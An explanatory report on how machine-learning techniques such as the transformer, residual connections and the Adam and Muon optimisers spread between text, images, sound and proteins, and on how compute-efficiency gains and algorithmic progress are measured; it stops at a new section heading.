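# How machine-learning advances spread between fields, and how fast algorithms improve

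## What an algorithmic advance is and how its size is expressed

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which engineers fit a program to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules for it. Most of today's well-known systems, including chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, are neural networks. Their makers have improved them partly by using more computation to build them, and partly through algorithmic advances, which are methods that produce better results with the same computation. Researchers often invent such a method for one modality, or kind of data, such as text, and those working on images or sound adopt it within a few years. This report covers why some techniques spread so readily between fields and how fast techniques as a whole improve.

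### The parts of a training run

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and large networks have billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. To improve it, engineers measure the error with a single number called the loss, which is high when the output is far from the right answer and low when it is close. A language model, for example, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is high if the model assigned a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

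A training run repeats one cycle many times. The program takes a batch of examples, computes the network's outputs and their loss, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. Modern systems are trained on an enormous scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

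Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, it is roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, an approximation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

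Designers make several choices before the run begins. The architecture determines which operations the network applies to its input, and in what order. For example, a convolutional network slides the same small filter across every patch of an image, while a transformer lets each position in a sequence use information from the others. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights in response to measured errors, including how large each change should be. The objective is what the loss measures, so it determines what the network becomes good at, such as predicting the next token or naming the object in a photograph. These choices, together with the data mix, the schedule and the remaining settings, make up the training recipe.

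Even small changes to a training recipe can matter a good deal. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers, at first cutting the size of the weight changes abruptly at set points in the run. Lowering it smoothly instead often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, although the final accuracy hardly differed. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy in 2022 rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits at its original size, modernising only the loss function, the optimiser and the regularisation (measures that stop a network from memorising its examples). Its error rate fell by 60%.

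### Three meanings of transfer

Each part of a recipe can be used outside the field where it was invented, and people in machine learning might call that "transfer". They also use the word for two other things, so it helps to ask what is being transferred.

When a technique spreads, only an idea moves. For example, a team that studies proteins adopts an architecture from translation, starts from random weights and trains on its own data. A team can also reuse a trained model, including its weights, usually by fine-tuning it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning as additional training after the first, broad stage (pre-training), typically on far less data. In the cases the paper surveyed, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Skill can also transfer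 between tasks within a single model, as when more pre-training on general text improves its answers to both arithmetic and factual questions.

This section is about how techniques spread between fields. How well a trained model can be reused in another field is poor evidence about that, because a language model's weights may be useless for proteins even when its architecture works very well for them.

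### Compute as the common unit

Karpathy's result also shows why advances are hard to compare. It isn't obvious whether a 60% lower error rate on digits is a bigger advance than one more percentage point of accuracy on photographs. Even on a single scale, equal gains are not equally hard. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. For a classic problem such as sorting, computer scientists measure how the amount of computation grows as the list gets longer. Image recognition has no such clear measure of difficulty, so Hernandez and Brown fixed the level of performance and counted the operations that successive networks needed to reach it.

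On this approach one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The factor is the compute-efficiency gain, or "compute-equivalent gain" in much of the literature. Davidson and colleagues set out how to find it:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and record its higher performance.
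3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In Davidson and colleagues' illustration, the improvement raises performance as much as five times the training compute would. They also require each run to use its compute optimally, because an inefficient baseline would make the improvement look larger than it is. They devised the procedure for post-training, the later stages that shape a model for use, but it does not depend on the stage.

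An improvement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark (a standard test) is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, for example, while extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. Hernandez and Brown also count only the final training run, so they understate the compute needed by a method that automatically tries out many candidate architectures. When a system does something for the first time, there is often no earlier system to compare it with. They suggest that scaling up an early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A series that begins with AlphaGo would leave out that gain.

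Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain in compute efficiency. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of some earlier year has 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in that year's terms. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, though a unit of compute achieves more over time, not less. Hernandez and Brown imagine someone scaling up the training of 2012 models with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, an estimate they call speculative.

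Effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, should be used with care. Compute and algorithms are complements, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, so one cannot simply extrapolate from growth in only one of them over many orders of magnitude. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, also complicates the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let that developer reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it would not produce higher abilities at 10²⁵ FLOP, as a rise in effective compute should.

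### From halving times to yearly factors

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. The name is slightly misleading because better data also counts, so Epoch AI prefers "software progress". Authors usually state the pace as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. Effective compute doubles in the same period, so its "doubling time" is the same number.

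A halving time of T months means 12/T halvings a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

| Halving time | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | about 180 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | about 10,000 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | about 33,000 times |

These rounded central estimates come from Hernandez and Brown for image classification, from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and from Ho and colleagues for language models. The ten-year column is only calculated from these estimates. Cutting the halving time from 16 months to 8 squares the total gain, so a difference that looks modest over one year becomes very large over ten.

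Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the rates at which algorithmic progress reduces the two add up. Ho and colleagues write this as 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_C, T_N and T_D are the halving times for compute, parameters and data. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given result each halve every 16 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

### Shifting the line and changing its slope

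The third step in the procedure above asks what an old method would have achieved with more compute. Developers seldom spend a modern budget on an old method to find out, so researchers extrapolate with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the network and its data grow, while E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data.

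For a score on which higher is better, the simplest scaling law is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score and models it as k × log(compute) + b. The slope k determines how much the score rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b sets the height of the line. An algorithmic improvement can change k, or it can raise b alone, which shifts the whole line up (or, equivalently, to the left).

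Suppose an old recipe scores 30 points at 10²⁰ FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. One improvement adds 10 points at every compute budget. Another adds nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP but raises the gain from each tenfold increase beyond that to 15 points.

| Training compute | Old recipe | Shifted line | Gain from shift | Steeper line | Gain from slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
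| 10²⁰ FLOP | 30 | 40 | 10 times | 30 | none |
| 10²² FLOP | 50 | 60 | 10 times | 60 | 10 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 70 | 80 | 10 times | 90 | 100 times |

The old recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to score 90, which is why the last row shows a factor of 100. A laboratory that ran its only test at 10²² FLOP could not tell the two improvements apart. One that tested at 10²⁰ would discard the steeper recipe as useless, and at 10¹⁸ the steeper recipe would do worse than the old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility for real algorithms in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If a developer adopts the steeper recipe and then only raises its budget from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the measured gain over the old recipe rises from 10 to 100 without any new invention.

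For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). Their experiments suggest that the move to transformers changed the slope. In their definition, the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C, so C is the old algorithm's budget. The table uses the new algorithm's budget instead. The two conventions give the same gain for a shifted line, but for the steeper line the gain at 10²² FLOP is 10 by the table's convention and about 4.6 by theirs.

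Most estimates of progress nonetheless assume parallel lines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this practice to how economists measure productivity, attributing to better technology any growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Analysts likewise attribute to algorithms any rise in capability that extra compute does not explain. But if a new method helps only at large scale, there is no single right way to divide the gain between algorithms and compute, because part of it requires both. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their 2025 paper but kept k fixed because they lacked the data to test it in detail.

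### Why spread bears on pace

An improvement that works in many fields is counted once in each. If a new optimiser halves the compute needed for images, text, sound and proteins, the records of all four fields show a halving. Each field's record therefore includes advances made elsewhere as well as its own, and a field with few researchers can progress quickly by adopting other fields' work. Similar rates of progress in vision and language are also weaker evidence of a general law than they seem, because the same few inventions may account for both.

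The image-classification record gives some support for this. Hernandez and Brown attributed the efficiency gains they found mainly to sparsity (leaving out many of the connections in a network), residual connections (paths that carry a signal past a layer unchanged), normalisation (keeping the numbers inside the network within a steady range), principled scaling and architecture search. They based this attribution mostly on indirect evidence. They described all five as "relatively task-agnostic", but thought it possible that the same techniques would bring only small gains on other kinds of task, such as certain reasoning problems.

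## How one architecture came to process text, images, sound and proteins

The transformer is the best-known architecture to have spread from one field to many others. Eight researchers at Google designed it for machine translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to replace the recurrent networks that most translation systems then used. A recurrent network has to process a sentence one position at a time, because each step needs the result of the one before, whereas a transformer processes every position in parallel during training. On English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, over 2 points better than the previous best. The large version took 3.5 days to train on eight graphics processors.

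### From tokens to an answer

A transformer turns its input into an answer in four steps:

1. A program cuts the data into tokens. For English and German, Vaswani and colleagues used a shared list of about 37,000 words and word fragments.
2. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in their smaller model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.
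3. A stack of layers with the same structure repeatedly updates the vectors. Each layer mixes them through an operation called attention, then passes each one separately through a small network.
4. An output layer converts the final vectors into whatever form the task requires. In translation, it gives a probability for each possible next word or fragment.

Attention lets the vector for one token take in information from the others. In "the bank of the river", for example, the vector for "bank" should reflect the presence of "river". Each layer multiplies every token's vector by learned weights to produce three shorter vectors, called its query, key and value. To update "bank", the program scores every token in the phrase by taking the dot product of that token's key with the query for "bank", which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns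 the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "bank" is the average of all the tokens' values, using these softmax weights.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the number of entries in each query and key. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and very large scores would push softmax into a range where the training signal almost disappears, so Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d_k. Their vectors had 64 entries, making the divisor 8. Each layer ran eight of these operations in parallel, with separate weights, so that it could pick up several kinds of relationship at once.

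The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens stand for. It doesn't depend on their order either, which is why the network needs the added position vectors. A convolutional network is designed for input that lies on a grid where neighbours matter most, and a recurrent network is designed for a sequence. To use a transformer on a new kind of data, researchers therefore have to work out how to divide the data into tokens and what the output should be, but they can keep the layers in between and the software that makes those layers run fast.

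### An image as 196 tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed how little has to change for photographs. The obvious token for an image is a pixel, but attention compares every token with every other, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. That makes about 2.5 billion pairs in each attention operation. They used square patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead:

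- The image is 224 / 16 = 14 patches wide and 14 high, which makes 196 tokens.
- Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
- Attention now compares 196² = 38,416 pairs, about 65,000 times fewer than with pixels.

The network multiplies each patch's 768 numbers by one learned table of weights to get the token's vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a token that does not correspond to any patch, and the output layer identifies the object in the photograph from that token's final vector. They copied the dimensions of their two smaller models from BERT, an earlier language model.

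The network had no built-in information that the image patches form a two-dimensional grid. Each patch had a learned position vector, as if the patches were words in a line, and encodings designed for two dimensions brought no significant improvement. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the grid from the data.

### From translation to robots

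Other fields took up the transformer at very different times, and some had to change much more than others.

The Speech-Transformer of 2018, an early application to sound, took as its input a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time, and shortened it with convolutional layers before applying attention. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system that DeepMind presented in late 2020, departed much further from the original transformer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which can serve as tokens, but the output has to be a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's researchers applied attention to a table of related proteins and to pairs of amino acids within the chain, and built a separate module to produce the coordinates.

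Image generators kept their convolutional networks longer. A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise step by step, and until 2022 the network that did this was nearly always a U-Net, a convolutional design from medical imaging. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) and produced better images than earlier U-Net models had. They concluded that the assumptions built into the U-Net were "not crucial".

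Their transformer processes a compressed image, so it does not work on pixels either. A separate convolutional network first compresses a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each point, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Cutting this grid into 2 by 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The transformer also receives information about how much noise remains and what the picture should show. A final layer reassembles the tokens into a grid, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Later designers adapted the transformer to written prompts. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) lists one variant that adds attention from image tokens to text, and another that uses separate weights for text and images but mixes them through attention. Most leading generators used U-Nets until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), which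 names OpenAI's video generator Sora and Stable Diffusion 3 among the systems that then adopted the transformer.

Google's robot-control model RT-1, released in December 2022, took camera images and a written instruction as input. Google divided each dimension of the robot's movement into 256 intervals, so the output layer could choose a movement much as a language model chooses a word.

| Use | Date | Time since June 2017 | Main changes |
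|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2018 | about a year | Shortened spectrogram as input |
| Image recognition | October 2020 | 3 years 4 months | Patches as tokens |
| Protein structure | late 2020 | about 3½ years | Attention over related proteins and pairs; coordinates as output |
| Image generation | December 2022 | 5½ years | Compressed image as input; a grid as output |
| Robot control | December 2022 | 5½ years | Images and instructions as input; movements as output |

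These are the dates of influential systems rather than first attempts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cite work from 2018 that applied attention to images, but only among neighbouring pixels to limit computation. Many such schemes gave promising results but needed complex engineering to run efficiently on the available chips. For images, much of the delay was therefore spent finding a version simple enough to use the existing hardware and software.

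### What image recognition gave to the transformer

Techniques also moved in the other direction. The residual connections in every transformer came from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) examined why very deep networks did worse than shallower ones. Extra layers shouldn't make a network fit its training data worse, because they could pass their input through unchanged. Yet going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 27.94% to 28.54%. Error on the training images rose too, so the problem was not just that the deeper network had memorised its examples.

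Their solution, the residual connection, was to add each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the block's layers compute. To pass x through unchanged, the layers only have to learn to output values near zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce their input exactly. The addition needs no extra weights and almost no extra compute. With this addition, going from 18 to 34 layers cut the error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

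Kaiming He and colleagues expected residual connections to work outside vision too. Eighteen months later, Vaswani and colleagues put one around the attention operation and another around the small network in every layer of the transformer. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the transformer to photographs in 2020, they brought back a component that image researchers had invented. Speech researchers also borrowed from vision. In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) found that speech papers on neural networks cited more vision research after 2012.

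Now that text and images share an architecture, researchers can move single components between them, though not always successfully. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five years of refinements to language models on a vision transformer. A simpler form of normalisation raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. But adding a gated layer that is popular in language models lowered accuracy from 84.16% to 83.70% when the network also used LayerScale, a learned scaling of each layer's output that many vision transformers already have. Wang and colleagues think that both components suppress some of the numbers passing through the network, and that together they suppress too many. They tested this only up to 449 million parameters and suggest that larger networks may not have the problem.

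### How much is due to attention

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much training compute as ResNets, the convolutional networks that He and colleagues had introduced, to reach the same performance. But the ResNet was five years old by then, and vision transformers soon came with new training recipes too, so attention is not necessarily a better operation than the ones it replaced.

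Liu, Mao and colleagues separated these influences in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). They started from a 50-layer ResNet and changed one thing at a time to make it more like Swin, a transformer for images that limits attention to small windows, but they never added attention. The compute needed to process an image stayed roughly constant, and they averaged each result over three runs.

| Cumulative change | Accuracy on ImageNet |
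|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1% |
| Training recipe similar to Swin's | 78.8% |
| More layers in the middle of the network; patches as input | 79.5% |
| Filters that treat each channel separately; wider network | 80.5% |
| Wider inner layers; 7 by 7 filters instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers; a different normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |
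| *For comparison: Swin, smallest version* | 81.3% |

The training recipe alone accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. The finished network, ConvNeXt, beat Swin without using attention. A version shaped like the plain vision transformer roughly equalled that transformer at three sizes (79.7% against 79.8%, 82.0% against 81.8%, and 82.6% for both). Liu and colleagues took all of these changes from vision transformers, so convolution gained a great deal from transformer research. Other researchers had already tried each change in convolutional networks, but not all of them together.

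*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, tested whether the transformer's advantage over convolutional networks appears with far more data. The team trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They kept the architecture unchanged and adjusted only simple settings. On logarithmic scales, error on held-out images fell in a straight line as compute rose, as it does for language models. The largest network reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with an extra step in fine-tuning. Three published vision transformers had scored 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that training them on the same chips would take 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core-hours respectively.

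The comparison was imperfect because the transformers' scores came from other papers, which used a slightly smaller dataset, and the NFNets were better suited to the TPU-v4 than to other chips. The result is still strong evidence against a large advantage for attention in image classification.

More recent work mostly agrees. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared how well the internal vectors of frozen image networks could predict finger measurements from photographs of hands. A ConvNeXt explained 40.5% of the variation, slightly more than the 37.9% explained by a vision transformer with the same kind of training. Training the ConvNeXt on a larger dataset raised this to 45.5%, and vision transformers with other training objectives reached about 55%, so data and objective mattered more than architecture.

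Convolution has also returned to image generation. *DiCo* (2025) reports that attention in trained diffusion transformers mostly captures local patterns, which convolution can capture with less computation. Its purely convolutional generator ran 2.7 times as fast as the largest model of Peebles and Xie and produced images that scored well on measures of quality. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced attention with a convolutional operation in another diffusion model. Generation was 18% faster, and the standard measure of image quality improved from 8.01 to 7.15 (lower is better).

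There are exceptions. On ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) found that vision transformers consistently beat U-Nets at three sizes, although the U-Nets did reasonably well. In ordinary image classification, the mid-sized transformer of Wang and colleagues scored 84.2%, compared with 83.8% for a ConvNeXt of similar size, but it used about 16% more compute per image.

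For text, the main alternatives to pure transformers are usually hybrids, which keep attention in some layers and use an operation that needs less compute in the rest. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared pure transformers with a design in which every fourth layer uses full attention and the others are recurrent. Under matched conditions, the hybrid needed less data and less compute to reach the same loss. The exponents of the fitted scaling laws were statistically indistinguishable, so there was no clear difference in how quickly loss fell with scale. The fits used models of 60 to 760 million parameters, and their values for larger models are projections. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a smaller test with a decision rule fixed in advance. A mix of convolution and attention predicted text 0.8% better than a pure transformer of the same size, but the two did not differ meaningfully on five question-answering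 and reasoning tasks.

The transformer's wide adoption is thus poor evidence that it was the best available architecture in every field. Smith and colleagues mention a different advantage: developers can use similar components for several modalities. A laboratory that already trains transformers on text can feed image patches into the same kind of network and reuse its code and experience. This reuse would be a good reason to choose the transformer even if a convolutional network did equally well on images.

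### Built-in assumptions and the amount of data

A convolutional network reuses its filters across the whole image, so what it learns about a cat in the left corner applies to a cat in the right corner. It also treats nearby pixels as related. Researchers call assumptions like these inductive biases. They are largely true of photographs, so the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. A vision transformer has few such assumptions and needs more data to compensate.

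Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how much more data vision transformers needed. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, vision transformers did worse than ResNets, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 14 million images, the two transformers performed about equally well. The larger transformers showed their full benefit and overtook the ResNets only with 303 million images. The researchers also compared a small transformer with a ResNet that used similar compute, training both on subsets of the largest dataset without extra measures against memorisation. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more.

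"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Later results suggest a more modest conclusion. NFNets, which have all the built-in assumptions of convolution, still kept up with transformers at 4 billion images, so the assumptions did no visible harm at that scale. Large datasets seem only to remove the disadvantage of leaving them out. That is enough to make a general architecture attractive, because its designers no longer need to know in advance which assumptions are right for each modality.

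Many designs combine a transformer with built-in assumptions about the data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a convolutional network in front of their transformer, it helped slightly at small compute budgets, but the benefit vanished for larger models. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution and attention throughout and reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet after training on a very large dataset, compared with 90.45% for the largest vision transformer of the time. The right assumptions can therefore still help at scale. AlphaFold 2 also took a mixed approach. Far fewer protein structures were known than there were photographs in ImageNet, and its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about geometry.

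### Long inputs and scarce data

The compute that the general design needs grows quickly with the length of the input. If an input has n tokens and each vector has d entries, the compute for attention grows with n² × d, while that for a recurrent layer grows with n × d². Attention therefore takes less compute when n is smaller than d. This was usually true of the sentences that Vaswani and colleagues translated, but with an input of 100,000 tokens, attention has to compare 10 billion pairs of tokens.

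At moderate lengths the problem is smaller than the formula suggests, because much of the compute goes into processing each token separately. Enlarging an image from 224 to 384 pixels on each side gives 2.9 times as many patches. Figures listed by Wang and colleagues show total compute rising about 3.2-fold for a standard vision transformer and 2.9-fold for a ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues warn that plain attention quickly becomes unworkable at the higher resolutions needed to locate or outline objects. Swin reduces the compute by restricting attention to small windows, which brings back the assumption that neighbours matter most.

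Designers of language models use similar windows in some layers and keep full attention in others. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that such hybrids had almost the same loss on ordinary text as a transformer with full attention throughout. On long texts, performance differed greatly between designs early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued. With enough data, using operations that need less computation in some layers may therefore reduce performance only slightly.

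Some fields don't have enough training data. Two models made for time series, such as sensor readings, had 2 million and 13 million training samples, while image networks learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) therefore reused image networks, with their trained weights, on time series. A network trained on 400 million images did better than one trained on 2 billion. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also classified the series more accurately than the usual vision transformer.

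## How optimisers, training objectives and fine-tuning methods cross between fields

A transformer needs a new way of splitting up the data for each modality, and often a new output layer. Most other parts of a training recipe need even less adaptation. An optimiser, for example, works only on gradients. The gradient for a weight measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A network with a billion weights produces a billion gradients for every batch, whether the batch contains photographs or sentences, and the optimiser uses them to make a small change to each weight.

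Training objectives involve the data, but they require only a way to corrupt an example, to hide part of it and predict that part, or to score an output. Nearly every kind of data allows at least one of these. Settings often don't carry over, though, such as how large the changes to the weights should be or how much of the input to hide.

### Adam

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies every gradient by one learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. This works badly when gradients differ widely in size, because a rate that suits one weight is far too large or too small for another. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g, and a running average v of the gradient's square. At step t it computes:

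m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

new weight = old weight − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The suggested defaults were α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction needed early in training because both averages start at zero. After the first step, m is only 0.1g, so Adam divides it by 1 − β₁ᵗ, which is 0.1 at that point, to recover g. It corrects v in the same way, using β₂.

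If a new task makes every gradient 100 times as large, m̂ and √v̂ both grow 100-fold and the step stays the same. A weight moves by about α at each step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. A sensible α therefore depends much less on the units of the loss than an ordinary learning rate does.

Kingma and Ba tested Adam on two kinds of data. On images of handwritten digits, it learned about as fast as gradient descent with momentum (which averages recent gradients), and both beat an older method called AdaGrad. On film reviews, represented by counts of 10,000 words, most of which were zero, AdaGrad beat momentum by a wide margin and Adam matched AdaGrad. Adam therefore kept up with the better of the two specialised methods on each task, although Kingma and Ba searched for the best settings each time. *Swing contract pricing* (2023), a paper on valuing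 a type of financial contract, calls Adam the default for training neural networks.

### Muon, from speed contests to trillion-parameter models

Adam treats every weight separately, although most of a transformer's weights belong to large tables, or matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and six co-authors published in 2024, makes use of that structure. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value). If a matrix of averaged gradients has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step goes almost entirely in the first direction. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal before taking the step, an operation called orthogonalisation. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give the procedure for each weight matrix:

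1. Multiply the old momentum matrix by 0.95 and add the new gradient.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that no strength exceeds 1. Call this X.
3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. Multiply X by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

The third step changes each strength x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵ without changing the directions. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and stays between about 0.7 and 1.1 from the second round on. These values are only roughly 1, but ten rounds gave no better training results than five.

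Muon's first successes came in contests to train small models quickly. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, Muon cut the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. The page also lists a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Muon moved from images to text almost immediately, but moving it to larger models was harder.

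Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found that Muon's advantage shrank with larger models and more text, and they made two changes. One was to add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already standard in AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. Without it, some weights grew too large for the computer's number format to represent precisely. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either the original or AdamW.

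Their other change was to the size of the steps. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry in Muon's update is 1/√max(A, B), so it is 1/32 if the longer side is 1,024 and 1/128 if it is 16,384. Large matrices therefore changed too slowly, and small ones could become unstable. Multiplying the update by 0.2√max(A, B) removes this dependence on matrix size and brings the update close to the size of a typical AdamW update. Teams could then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW, which made switching much easier. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now offers this adjustment as an option in its version of Muon.

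In Moonshot's own comparison, Muon needed about 52% of the training compute that AdamW needed for the same performance, a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.9 times. The company then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. There was still doubt about larger models. AdamW can update each weight separately, so thousands of processors can share the work, whereas Muon needs the whole weight matrix. *Dion* (2025) examined the consequences for a model like Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation, but the existing software would make many processors repeat the same work, and the optimiser would become a bottleneck.

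Several developers nonetheless adopted Muon within months. According to Apte's *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes all use Muon as their main optimiser. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights.) The table gives Apte's figures for three of these models.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens |
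|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion |

The largest model has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. Developers who do not publish their recipes may use something else. AdamW still trains some parts of these models, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors.

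For Kimi K2, Moonshot also had to rescale the weights that produce queries and keys whenever attention scores grew too large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the full run had no sudden jumps in loss. Weight decay may also need adjusting. When Apte reduced it along with the learning rate during training, his largest model, with 932 million parameters, reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. He tested this only on text.

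An optimiser that relies on the shape of the weights is also somewhat less portable than Adam. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. But the smaller model combined attention with Mamba, a recurrent design, and its convolutional weights trained better with AdamW. Muon also did no better than AdamW when Moonshot's researchers used it to fine-tune a public model, according to *MuonAll* (2025).

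People still try Muon in distant fields, because its code is short and public. The developers of nequip, a program that learns the forces between atoms, copied the orthogonalisation function from Jordan's repository and recorded that they had not altered it.

### Settings that survive a change of size

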